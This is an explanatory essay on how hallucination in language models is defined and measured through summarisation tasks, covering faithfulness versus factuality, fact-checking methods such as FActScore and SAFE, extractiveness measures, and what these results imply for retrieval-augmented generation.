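# Why hallucination is studied through summarisation, and what the results say about retrieval-augmented generation

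## Hallucination, summarisation and retrieval-augmented generation

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, a fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next, which it learns to do from an enormous body of training text. Its output tends to read smoothly whether or not anything supports it. Researchers call smooth but unsupported text hallucination. Examples include a court case that never took place, a wrong date of birth, and a detail in a summary that is not in the source document.

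Measuring how often a model hallucinates is harder than spotting a single hallucination. A common approach is to give the model a document, ask for a summary, and check whether the summary contains anything the document does not support. Companies and researchers also use the results to judge how far to trust retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a model answers questions from what the search finds. Whether the results support such judgments depends on a few distinctions that researchers do not name consistently.

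### Two senses of hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" back to computer vision, where it was a term of approval for software that fills in plausible detail in an image. In work on language, it first meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the document does not support. In both language uses, the fault lies in the relation between the output and the source text it is supposed to be based on.

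Models later became good enough to answer questions without a source document, and researchers began to use "hallucination" for false statements as well. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate the resulting confusion with an example about Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage that gives Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

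The terms faithfulness and factuality keep these senses apart. A summary is faithful if it agrees with the source, whether or not the source is true, and factual if it agrees with the world, whether or not the source mentions the matter. If a passage gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful but wrong. One that silently corrects it to 100 °C is true, but a strict checker will mark it as a hallucination because it departs from the source.

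In a task with a source, hallucination means content the source does not support, and in a task without one it means false content. The terms "factual" and "faithful" also need some care. Ji and colleagues define them as above, but note that some earlier work treated the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms synonyms. A score for "factual consistency" usually measures faithfulness.

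### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) sorted unfaithful content by where it came from. They treated a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the document did not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count as hallucinations.

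Their worked example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One model's summary began with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The model combined Khan and the office of mayor, both mentioned in the article, into a claim the article does not support. This is an intrinsic hallucination, an error that misrepresents material in the source.

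Another model wrote of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". No Nigel appears in the article, so the first name is an extrinsic hallucination, an addition that the source neither contains nor implies. It probably came from Nigel Farage, the best-known leader of UKIP, the UK Independence Party. The article does mention UKIP, because Goldsmith hoped to win over some of its supporters, so calling him the party's leader is an intrinsic hallucination, one that misrepresents material in the source. The sentence reads smoothly despite both errors.

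Extrinsic content can also be true. A third model placed the election in 2016, which is correct, although the article does not date it. The journalist who wrote the BBC's own one-sentence summary had added the same year. Maynez and colleagues argue for accepting such additions when they are factual and improve the summary, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are warier, because a reader cannot verify the additions from the source. That wariness looks justified for the models of that period, since more than nine in ten extrinsic hallucinations in the study by Maynez and colleagues were wrong. Later annotators have tried to separate out the harmless cases. In FaithBench, a collection of human-labelled summaries, they labelled content "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, as Tamber, Bao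 and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Without such a label, a true addition like "2016" counts the same as a false one like "Nigel".

Papers define the two types slightly differently. Ji and colleagues call output "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source, and "extrinsic" if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. Describing Khan as a "former London mayor" is harder to classify. The article reports that Johnson will step down after two terms, which does not rule out that Khan held the office at some earlier time. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as intrinsic because the model misused information in the article, but under Ji and colleagues' definition it could count as extrinsic. It is therefore risky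 to compare the rate of either type across papers. The combined rate is less affected, because the phrase is unsupported under both definitions.

The terms clash more seriously in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built largely at Meta. It measures hallucination against what the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data, and calls output extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics were the Tokyo games. By late 2024 that was out of date, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination, because the training data supports it. If the model instead reads a document that puts the 2024 games on Mars, and answers "Paris" when asked where the document places them, *HalluLens* does count it, although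 the games were in fact held there. The intrinsic category includes both contradictions of the input and additions to it, so it is close to the older idea of unfaithfulness as a whole. The extrinsic category has little to do with the "Nigel" sort of error.

### What the model may draw on

An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the document, while an abstractive summary restates the content in new words, which can introduce errors. Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and answering questions from an organisation's documents, runs the *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), a public ranking of models by how often their summaries contain content the source doesn't support. In the leaderboard's documentation, Vectara accepts that a program that only copied and pasted would have no hallucinations. The ranking measures consistency with the document, and Vectara leaves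 the quality of the summary to other tests.

Unlike summarisation, open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, has no source document that limits what the model may write. Maynez and colleagues say that this kind of task requires a model to hallucinate, which is right in their sense of the word, because a story needs content that its opening line doesn't support. In a summary, adding unsupported content is a fault, and they suggest that extrinsic hallucinations arise when a summariser generates text too much as it would in an open-ended task and strays from the document.

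Question answering sits between these, and researchers divide it by analogy with exams. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, use "closed-book" for questions that a model must answer from what it learned in training, like a student who has memorised the material. In an open-book task, the model can search an outside collection but isn't told where the answer is. Reading comprehension is easier still, because the model receives a passage that contains the answer.

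*NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small language models whose training data is open to inspection, reports that accuracy rises sharply at every model size when the model receives a passage containing the answer. The relative gain is smaller on average for larger models, which retain more from training.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, turns a closed-book task into an open-book one by searching for relevant text and giving it to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For each question, a component called the retriever finds the few passages that match best, and a language model writes an answer with the question and passages as input. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine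 queries, the better of their two versions matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time. A closed-book model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) scored 34.5%, although the model that wrote the RAG system's answers had only 400 million. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the writing model together. Vectara describes a simpler arrangement, in which the system gives retrieved text to a general-purpose model, called the reader, and tells it to use nothing else.

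A model told to use only the retrieved passages may still draw on its memory. Vectara's *Measuring Hallucinations in RAG Systems* raises this problem, and the company offered its hallucination detector as the solution. Memory can also help. Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items correctly even when the right answer was in none of the retrieved passages. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages. Any that came from memory alone were true but unfaithful to the passages, like the corrected boiling point. Whether they count as successes depends on whether the evaluator defines hallucination as a false statement or as one the passages don't support.

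Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports a hallucination rate should first state what information the model had access to and what determines whether a claim is true. Their comparison of tasks, slightly simplified, follows.

| Task | What the model can see | What decides whether a claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | The whole document | The document |
| Closed-book question | Only the question; the model relies on memory | Facts about the world |
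| RAG | The retrieved passages, with memory in the background | The whole searchable collection and world knowledge; documents override memory |

A summary is checked against the same text that the model sees. In RAG the two texts differ, because the search retrieves only part of the collection and may retrieve the wrong part. An answer can be fully faithful to the retrieved passages and still be wrong by the standard in the last column.

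### The two claims

Vectara gave two reasons for testing models on summaries when it launched the leaderboard in November 2023. The first was that outsiders cannot tell whether a model's answer to an arbitrary question is hallucinated, because they do not know what data the model trained on. Vectara argued that a checker working without a reference text would need to know about as much as the models it was checking. With a document to compare against, the checker needs only a good grasp of the language. The second reason was that the model in a RAG system summarises search results, so the ranking should also indicate how accurate models are in such systems. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025) repeated both arguments in nearly the same words in August of that year. When Vectara later moved to a larger and harder set of documents, it kept summarisation as the test and presented the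 result as a leaderboard for RAG and for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

Like Vectara, Tamber and colleagues, a group that includes Vectara staff and academic researchers, studied hallucination in RAG mainly through summarisation, though they also extended their method to question answering. By contrast, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives models separate scores for answering from memory, answering with search, staying grounded in a supplied text, and handling images, on the view that each measures a different aspect of factuality. It then averages the four scores into a headline figure. Liu and colleagues warn that a model can improve on summarisation faithfulness while its factual accuracy gets worse.

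The case for studying hallucination through summaries rests on two claims. The first is that unsupported content is easier to detect when the model is given a source than in open-ended generation. The second is that answering from retrieved documents is much like summarising, so a model's error rate on summaries can be used to estimate its error rate in a RAG system. Vectara limited this second claim in *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the technical post that accompanied the launch, to systems "when provided with accurate search results".

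## Why a source text makes unsupported content easier to detect

Vectara argues for checking summaries because outsiders do not know a model's training data, and because a judge needs broad knowledge of the world to check a claim without a reference text but only a grasp of the language to check a summary. In the documentation of its 2023 leaderboard, Vectara also concludes that the hallucination rate on summaries is "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall", which goes well beyond what these premises support.

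Most commercial models' training data is secret, which makes it hard to detect hallucination in the sense of content that a model made up rather than repeated from that data. The secrecy hardly affects tests of whether an answer is true, because those need other sources, such as a film's credits to find out who directed it. Bang and colleagues separate the two questions when they compare two tests of long answers. LongFact compares an answer with search engine results, and so measures whether it is true at the time of checking. Their own test, LongWiki, looks for departures from the training data.

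A model that detects unsupported content in summaries can be much smaller than the models that write them. Vectara's own detector had 184 million parameters, while Llama 2 70B, one of the models it scored, had 70 billion. Maynez and colleagues contrast summarisation with open-ended writing, which requires invention. This difference also makes summaries easier to check. In an essay or a story, a checker must first work out which sentences the writer offers as fact, but it can skip this step for a summary because the document must support every sentence.

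### Support and truth as two checks

Let *c* be a claim, *S* the source and *W* the world. The two checks are then:

*support(c, S)* = 1 if *c* appears in *S* or follows from it, and 0 otherwise.

*truth(c, W)* = 1 if *c* is the case in *W*, and 0 otherwise.

A checker can read the whole source text, but it can't read a complete record of the world. To judge whether a claim is true, it has to rely on a limited collection of documents. In practice, it checks whether those documents support the claim and treats the result as an estimate of whether the claim is true. Errors arise when the documents contain a falsehood or leave out something true.

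Checking whether a claim is supported requires only the source document. If the checker reads the whole document and finds nothing that supports the claim, the claim is unsupported by definition. Checking whether a claim is true requires finding evidence first, and that search has no definite end. A fact missing from ten web pages may be on the eleventh, so a claim may still be true when a search finds no evidence for it.

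Checking whether a claim is true can also require a date, because the correct answer may change. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a test from 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and found that the answers to 46% of them can change over time. One question is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. They therefore attached a date to every verdict. Checking whether a source supports a claim never requires a date, because the source text stays the same.

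### The Veeru Devgan summary

An example from Vectara's launch post illustrates both checks. The passage was one 14-word sentence describing Veeru Devgan as an Indian stunt and action choreographer and film director in Bollywood. Google's PaLM Chat was instructed to stick to the passage but returned a paragraph of family ties and film credits.

| Claim in the output | In the passage? | True? |
|---|---|---|
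| He is a Bollywood stunt and action choreographer and film director | Yes | Yes |
| He is the father of the actor Ajay Devgn | No | Yes |
| He is the father of the director Anil Devgan | No | No, according to Vectara's web search, which gave him as Anil's brother |
| He has worked in over 100 films | No | Depends on a full filmography, and on what counts as working on a film |
| He is among the industry's most sought-after action choreographers | No | A matter of opinion |
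| He directed *Phool Aur Kaante* | No | No, Kuku Kohli did |
| He directed *Zakhm* | No | No, Mahesh Bhatt did |

Anyone who reads English can fill in the middle column in a minute, even if they have never heard of Devgan. Filling in the last column takes a separate search for nearly every row, and the answers depend on how reliable the search results are. Even after searching, two rows can't be answered with a plain yes or no.

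The middle column is quick to fill in partly because it records so little. The correct statement about Ajay Devgn gets the same "No" as the invented directing credits, so someone who wants to know whether the paragraph would mislead a reader still needs the last column.

### How sharp the edge of support is

Another passage in Vectara's post is less clear-cut. Police searched a warehouse near Ashbourne, found plants in what they called "an elaborate grow house", and arrested a man. PaLM's summary described cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. Vectara lists both the cannabis and the value as additions. The value clearly is, but most readers would infer that the plants were cannabis, and Maynez and colleagues told their annotators not to count anything a reader can infer from the document as a hallucination.

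Almost nothing follows from a text alone. Readers bring background knowledge, *B*, so the check is really *support(c, S + B)*. If *B* contains only the meanings of words, "cannabis" is unsupported. If it includes some familiarity with police reports, "cannabis" follows. If it includes everything a well-informed person knows, Devgan's being the father of Ajay Devgn follows too, and checking support becomes the same as checking truth. In an example of human writing from Maynez and colleagues, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, so "President Obama" in the journalist's summary is, strictly, a hallucination.

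In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) keep *B* very small. They call a claim hallucinated if the supplied text does not support it, even if other sources do. For example, if a source describes how a city carried out a public transport policy and the summary adds that the policy aimed at sustainability, they count the addition as a hallucination unless the source states that aim. Claims were still hard to judge under this strict rule. George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on summaries of scientific abstracts. They agreed with every verdict that a claim was supported, but with only 66% of the verdicts that a claim was unsupported. Non-expert contractors agreed with one another on only 38% of unsupported claims.

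In the study by Maynez and colleagues, annotators agreed less about support than about truth. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.67 to 0.73 for support and 0.88 to 0.91 for truth. The support task was harder, because annotators had to sort individual words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic. For truth, they gave a one-sentence summary a single verdict and could use Wikipedia and Google. That verdict was often easy, since most of those summaries contained a plain error. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that understanding the language is enough to judge support. Annotators with a source know where to look, but they still have to agree on how much the text implies.

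### Checking open-ended text against Wikipedia and the web

Researchers who check open-ended text usually deal with the missing source by choosing one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for short biographies and compared them with Wikipedia. They split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each, and calculated:

*score* = atomic facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ all atomic facts in the biography

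A model's score is the average over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues explicitly set aside whether a fact is true of the world and ask whether a source that users trust supports it, so *truth(c, W)* becomes *support(c, Wikipedia)*. The method assumes that nobody can dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that Wikipedia does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps all three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they fit these assumptions fairly well, and warn against using the method where facts are nuanced or open to debate.

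If checkers treat Wikipedia as a complete record of the facts, they can finish searching it, and by convention they count a claim missing from it as an error. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers. Seven fell into a class made up largely of facts that Wikipedia would presumably have mentioned if they were true. One was that an actor had given money to charities, which could be true even if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

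The same study supports Vectara's premise about judges, although it predates Vectara's statement by six months. When ChatGPT judged the atomic facts from memory, it estimated that 82.1% of those in biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, were correct, while human checkers found 42.5%. For ChatGPT's own biographies, the figures were 90.1% and 58.3%. When ChatGPT had Wikipedia passages to read, its estimates fell to 47.6% for InstructGPT's biographies and 65.1% for its own, much closer to the human figures.

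Human checking cost about $4 per biography, for 26 to 41 facts. Min and colleagues report that their automatic version comes within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no single version was that close for all three systems. The version that was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. These are errors in an average, in which a false fact the checker accepts cancels out a true one it rejects, so individual verdicts are less reliable than the 2-point figure implies.

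SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses Google instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, discards irrelevant ones, and by default runs five searches per fact before judging it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE with FActScore and with the paper's own method, BAFE, which checks one Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only for facts that fail. Three people who could use the internet freely judged 786 facts from biographies, and each method was scored on how often it matched their majority view. FActScore matched it on 70% of the facts, took 40 seconds per response and cost 2 cents. SAFE matched it on 84%, but took nearly 29 minutes and cost 49 cents. BAFE matched it on 89%, took about 7 minutes and cost 7 cents.

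Part of FActScore's low figure comes from a difference in definition, since the annotators could look beyond Wikipedia, while FActScore checks only one Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The director appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. More surprisingly, BAFE did better than SAFE with fewer searches, so a larger *E* is not always better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to duplicate results and to snippets that lack context and can mislead the judge.

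Later methods mostly try to make checking faster or less noisy. VeriScore checks only verifiable claims and leaves out opinions and suggestions, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster alternative. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting text into atomic facts causes its own errors, because the fragments lose context or change meaning. Its method checks simple sentences whole and splits only structurally complex ones. It had the best average score across five underlying models in the paper's comparison with earlier methods, but that comparison merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into one label, so a false claim counts the same as one the search found too little evidence to judge.

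### The same claims with different evidence

Niwa and colleagues come closest to testing the detectability argument directly, because they kept the claims the same and varied the evidence. They took 1,738 claims from language models' answers to the study's 85 questions. Six models labelled each claim as supported, refuted or undecided on the evidence. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three labels equally. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

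| Evidence given to the judge | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Four smaller Japanese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.49 |
| The deciding passage | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.75 |
| A long extract from the page around it | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46–0.62 |

When given the deciding passage, models of 8 to 12 billion parameters score close to the two commercial ones. This fits Vectara's premise that a judge with a source can be small. When the judge has to find the passage among ten pages, the weakest model drops almost to its score from memory, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 do almost as well as they do with a single page. A strong reader can therefore close much of the gap, provided that the passage has already been retrieved. In this experiment, the extracts always included the passage on which the human annotators relied. Even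 with that passage supplied, a score of 0.77 is still short of perfect.

The low scores from memory are also partly due to the design of the test. About a third of the claims are labelled "undecided" because annotators could not settle them from the pages they had, and a model working from memory has no way to determine what was on those pages.

The human labels cost about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, or roughly $2.50 per judgment, even though the annotators worked from pages collected in advance. Min and colleagues paid between 10 and 15 cents per atomic fact. Pay and procedure differ too much to compare these prices directly, but a company couldn't afford to recheck every new model by hand at either price.

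Without a source text, a fact-checking system has to search for evidence that may not exist. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, used 540 medical questions with long answers in which clinicians had marked factual errors. Their system split the answers into claims, retrieved ten passages for each from a collection of 30.3 million, and had a model give a verdict. On a subset that clinicians had double-checked, GPT-5.4 with the best retriever caught 25.6% of the errors when only a "refuted" verdict counted as an alarm. When "no evidence" and "ambiguous" also counted, it caught 55.8%, but the share of false alarms rose from 44% to 53%. Whoever runs such a system has to decide whether to flag claims that the retrieved passages neither support nor refute, and neither choice works well.

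The same system caught 81.4% of the errors in SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research articles. The collection contained about 90% of the passages needed to check those claims. Expert-written claims are also tidier than a chatbot's, so the collection's coverage may not explain the whole difference. When the system searched Google instead of the medical collection, the share of errors it caught in the clinicians' subset fell to 17.4%, and more reasoning effort did not raise it.

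Huang and colleagues conclude that the limit is inherent in retrieving evidence first and judging the claim afterwards, because a fabricated claim may have no evidence for or against it in any collection. Their argument is persuasive for fabrications, but one set of answers about mental health and prenatal care is narrow evidence for a conclusion about all open-ended checking.

### Whether the easier check measures truthfulness

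Vectara's premises mostly hold, although the line between supported and unsupported content is less clear than Vectara allowed, and the advantage over checking open-ended answers is smaller for biographies than for medicine. But it does not follow that summaries are a good analogue of overall truthfulness. A summary is easy to check because it can be compared with the document instead of with everything known about the world. The document also supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to draw from its own knowledge, and truthfulness without a document depends largely on that knowledge.

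The biography studies show how much a model's accuracy depends on what it already knows. Min and colleagues found that the share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for biographies of different lengths, and its accuracy fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. After testing several explanations, they attributed the drop to the model running out of facts it knew well. A model summarising an article about an obscure person is given the facts, so its score would be a poor measure of either weakness.

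PaLM Chat added film credits to a one-sentence passage after being told not to, and a model that adds unsupported details to a summary may still do the same when it answers from memory. If this tendency causes many of the errors in both settings, models that summarise accurately should also tend to be more truthful on other tasks. Testing this requires scores for the same models on both kinds of task, because the fact that summaries are easy to check isn't evidence for or against it.

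## How much of a summary can be extracted from its source

The hallucination rate on summaries depends partly on extractability, the degree to which a correct output can be copied or directly restated from the source. A program that copies sentences out of a document has much less opportunity to add unsupported claims than one that rewrites, combines and explains. A low rate may therefore mean that a model represents sources accurately, or only that the task could be done largely by copying.

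### From copying to outside knowledge

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) describe five levels between a search engine, which returns passages from web pages, and a chatbot, which writes its own text. They studied answers with citations, but the levels fit summaries too.

| Level | What the writer does with the source | How the output relates to the source |
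|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Returns passages as they stand | Identical |
| Quoted | Joins quotations with a few linking words | Contains it word for word |
| Paraphrased | Rewords it and keeps all the information | Each follows from the other |
| Entailed | Rewords it, drops details, draws conclusions | Output follows from source |
| Abstractive | May also add claims from elsewhere | Part of the output may not follow |

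Summarisation researchers use "abstractive" more broadly, for any summary in new words, including a perfectly faithful one.

Some correct answers cannot be copied from the sources. One question in the study asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The sources describe one director as Argentine and the other as British. The correct answer is "No", but no source states this, so a system limited to quotations can only quote the two nationalities.

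Everything down to the entailed level is faithful by definition, so identifying hallucination means distinguishing conclusions drawn from the source from claims added to it. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow paraphrases, facts combined from different parts of the text, broader or narrower terms, and reasonable implications, provided the original meaning supports them. That condition doesn't settle hard cases such as the "cannabis" in the Ashbourne summary.

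A source makes output easier to check, but this advantage shrinks as the output moves away from the source's wording. Worledge and colleagues had 31 crowd workers rate answers to 480 questions. Usefulness ratings were more than 200% higher for answers that GPT-4 wrote without sources, with citations added afterwards, than for plain search snippets. However, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations was less than half as high, at 43.4%. Checking a sentence from those GPT-4 answers took up to three times as long as checking one built from quotations. Rewording the quotations without changing their content increased checking time by over 40%.

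### Coverage and density

Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news articles with their published summaries, introduced two measures of copying that later researchers adopted. Both start by finding the copied fragments. A program begins at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the source. It marks that run as a fragment and continues after it. If a word has no match, the program counts it as new and moves to the next. With |*f*| for the number of words in a fragment and |*Y*| for the number of words in the summary, the measures are:

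*coverage* = sum of |*f*| over all fragments ÷ |*Y*|

*density* = sum of |*f*|² over all fragments ÷ |*Y*|

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in fragments copied from the source. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. Long fragments get more weight in this average, so density separates a summary that lifts whole phrases from one that reuses scattered words. A summary copied in one piece has a density equal to its own length, so density is hard to compare between summaries of very different lengths.

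The Ashbourne summary from Vectara's launch post shows how the measures work. PaLM's sentence has 23 words. It opens with "Police have arrested a man in his late 40s", and then reports that "cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000" had turned up in a warehouse near the town. Ignoring capital letters, the matches with the passage are:

| Copied fragment | Words | Words squared |
|---|---|---|
| a man in his late 40s | 6 | 36 |
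| a warehouse near Ashbourne | 4 | 16 |
| were found | 2 | 4 |
| police / arrested / plants / an / in | 1 each | 1 each |
| **Total** | **17** | **61** |

Coverage is 17/23, or 0.74, and density is 61/23, or 2.65. About three quarters of the summary's words come from the passage, despite the two additions. Of the six new words, "have" and "after" add no information, while "cannabis", "worth", "estimated" and "£100,000" are part of the additions. The "an" before "estimated" counts as copied only because the passage contains "an elaborate grow house".

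High coverage does not guarantee faithfulness either, because copying protects against additions much better than against misrepresentation. Grusky and colleagues warn that a writer can rearrange an article's words to convey ideas the article does not contain. For example, the invented sentence "Police were arrested at the scene" is false, but it takes every word from the Ashbourne passage. Its coverage is 1.0 and its density is 3.0, both higher than PaLM's.

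### The study of 500 BBC articles

The best-known measurements of hallucination in summaries come from Maynez and colleagues in 2020. Developers have long since replaced the models in that study, but readers can still learn a lot from its design about what hallucination rates mean.

The study used 500 articles from XSum, a dataset of BBC news stories in which each summary is the one-sentence introduction the journalist wrote above the story. Four systems summarised each article. PtGen could copy words from the article as well as generate its own, TConvS2S and TranS2S used two other designs, and only BertS2S had first been trained on a large body of general text. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each of the 2,000 system summaries and in the journalists' 500. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in it. The figures are percentages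 of summaries.

| Writer | Misrepresents the article | Adds to the article | Either | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |

Most of the errors are additions of information that is not in the source. Summaries from PtGen, which has a copying mechanism, had the fewest additions but misrepresented the source most often, as the "Police were arrested" example would suggest.

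The last row shows that the journalists did worse than two of the four systems by this measure. Maynez and colleagues did not check the journalists' sentences for truth because they presumed them to be accurate, so the similar rates do not mean that the journalists were as unreliable as the systems.

Maynez and colleagues chose XSum partly because a system cannot do well on it by copying sentences from the article. Copying works on other datasets, which makes them poor tests of whether a system can restate an article faithfully. XSum's single-sentence summaries are also quicker to annotate. However, each summary is the article's original introduction, which often contains facts that the rest of the story never repeats, such as a full name, a job title or a year. The summaries are used for training as well as testing, and training rewards a model for predicting the journalist's sentence word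 by word. If that sentence gives a year that the article lacks, the model cannot learn where the year came from, but it can learn that such sentences usually include one and supply a likely candidate.

Maynez and colleagues concluded from the high rates on XSum that hallucination must also be a problem in datasets with longer summaries, which they expected to be harder. Later evidence supports this only weakly. In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, Marfurt and Henderson (2022) called XSum an outlier and turned to CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset whose summaries copy heavily from their sources. They adapted existing error labels for 250 summaries by BART, a pretrained model then widely used in summarisation research. Although the summaries averaged more than 60 words, only 23 of them (9.2%) contained a hallucination, and only 57 of 15,700 words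 (0.4%) were hallucinated. The models and labelling rules differ from those in the XSum study, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 9% on CNN/DailyMail and 73% on XSum, so much of it must come from the data.

### Separating faithfulness from copying

A sentence copied from the source always passes a check for whether the source supports it, as Vectara accepts. Maynez and colleagues make the same point about automatic checkers, noting that any document supports its own first sentence. They recommend pairing such a checker with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When they used a checker to choose the best-supported of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone, but the ROUGE score for single words was 35.9, down from 38.4. Part of that fall was unavoidable because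 the other three systems had lower ROUGE scores than BertS2S.

*FEQA* (2020), which proposes a checker based on question answering, reports that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences become more abstractive. If so, a researcher could, perhaps unknowingly, make a summariser look more faithful simply by making it copy more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested whether more copying alone makes summaries more faithful. They sorted the training examples in Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence, into four groups by the coverage of the human-written headline. They then trained a separate copy of BART on each group, with no technique for improving faithfulness. Three annotators judged each model's output on 200 articles. From the least to the most extractive model, coverage rose from 50% to 87%. The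 faithfulness score, which is the average share of annotators who judged an output faithful, rose from 72% to 89%, a gain of 17 points from more copying alone.

The four control models give a curve that shows how much faithfulness to expect at each level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues call a system's distance from this curve its *effective faithfulness*. The table applies this measure to two published methods and to their own. Loss Truncation discards training examples that are unusually hard for the model to predict, and DAE training ignores summary words that an automatic checker marks as unsupported. The "expected" column is a straight-line estimate between neighbouring control models.

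| System | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Expected at that coverage (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector by Ladhak and colleagues | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Both published methods beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but neither did better than a model that had only learned to copy as much from the source (last column). DAE training did do better than such a model on a second dataset, made up of how-to articles. The selector generates one candidate from each of the four control models and picks the most abstractive one that a trained checker accepts. Its advantage is small given a sample of 200 articles, although it also appeared on the how-to data.

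Using human judgments to select the most abstractive of the faithful candidates for each article gave a faithfulness score of 98% at a coverage of only 64%. For nearly every article, at least one model had written a faithful summary, often without heavy copying. The trade-off between faithfulness and abstraction therefore reflects how these models behaved on average and is not a limit on what a summary can be.

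The link between new wording and hallucination seems to be weaker in stronger models. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected human judgments on 2,025 summaries by nine models, using texts that an automatic check had flagged as likely to cause hallucinations. On average, about 97% of the sentences written by Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo were faithful, against 84% for BART. Among the proprietary models, Lee and colleagues found no statistical relationship between faithfulness and the share of word sequences that were not in the source. This is weak evidence, because there were only three such models and all scored between 96% and 98%, which leaves little variation for new wording to explain.

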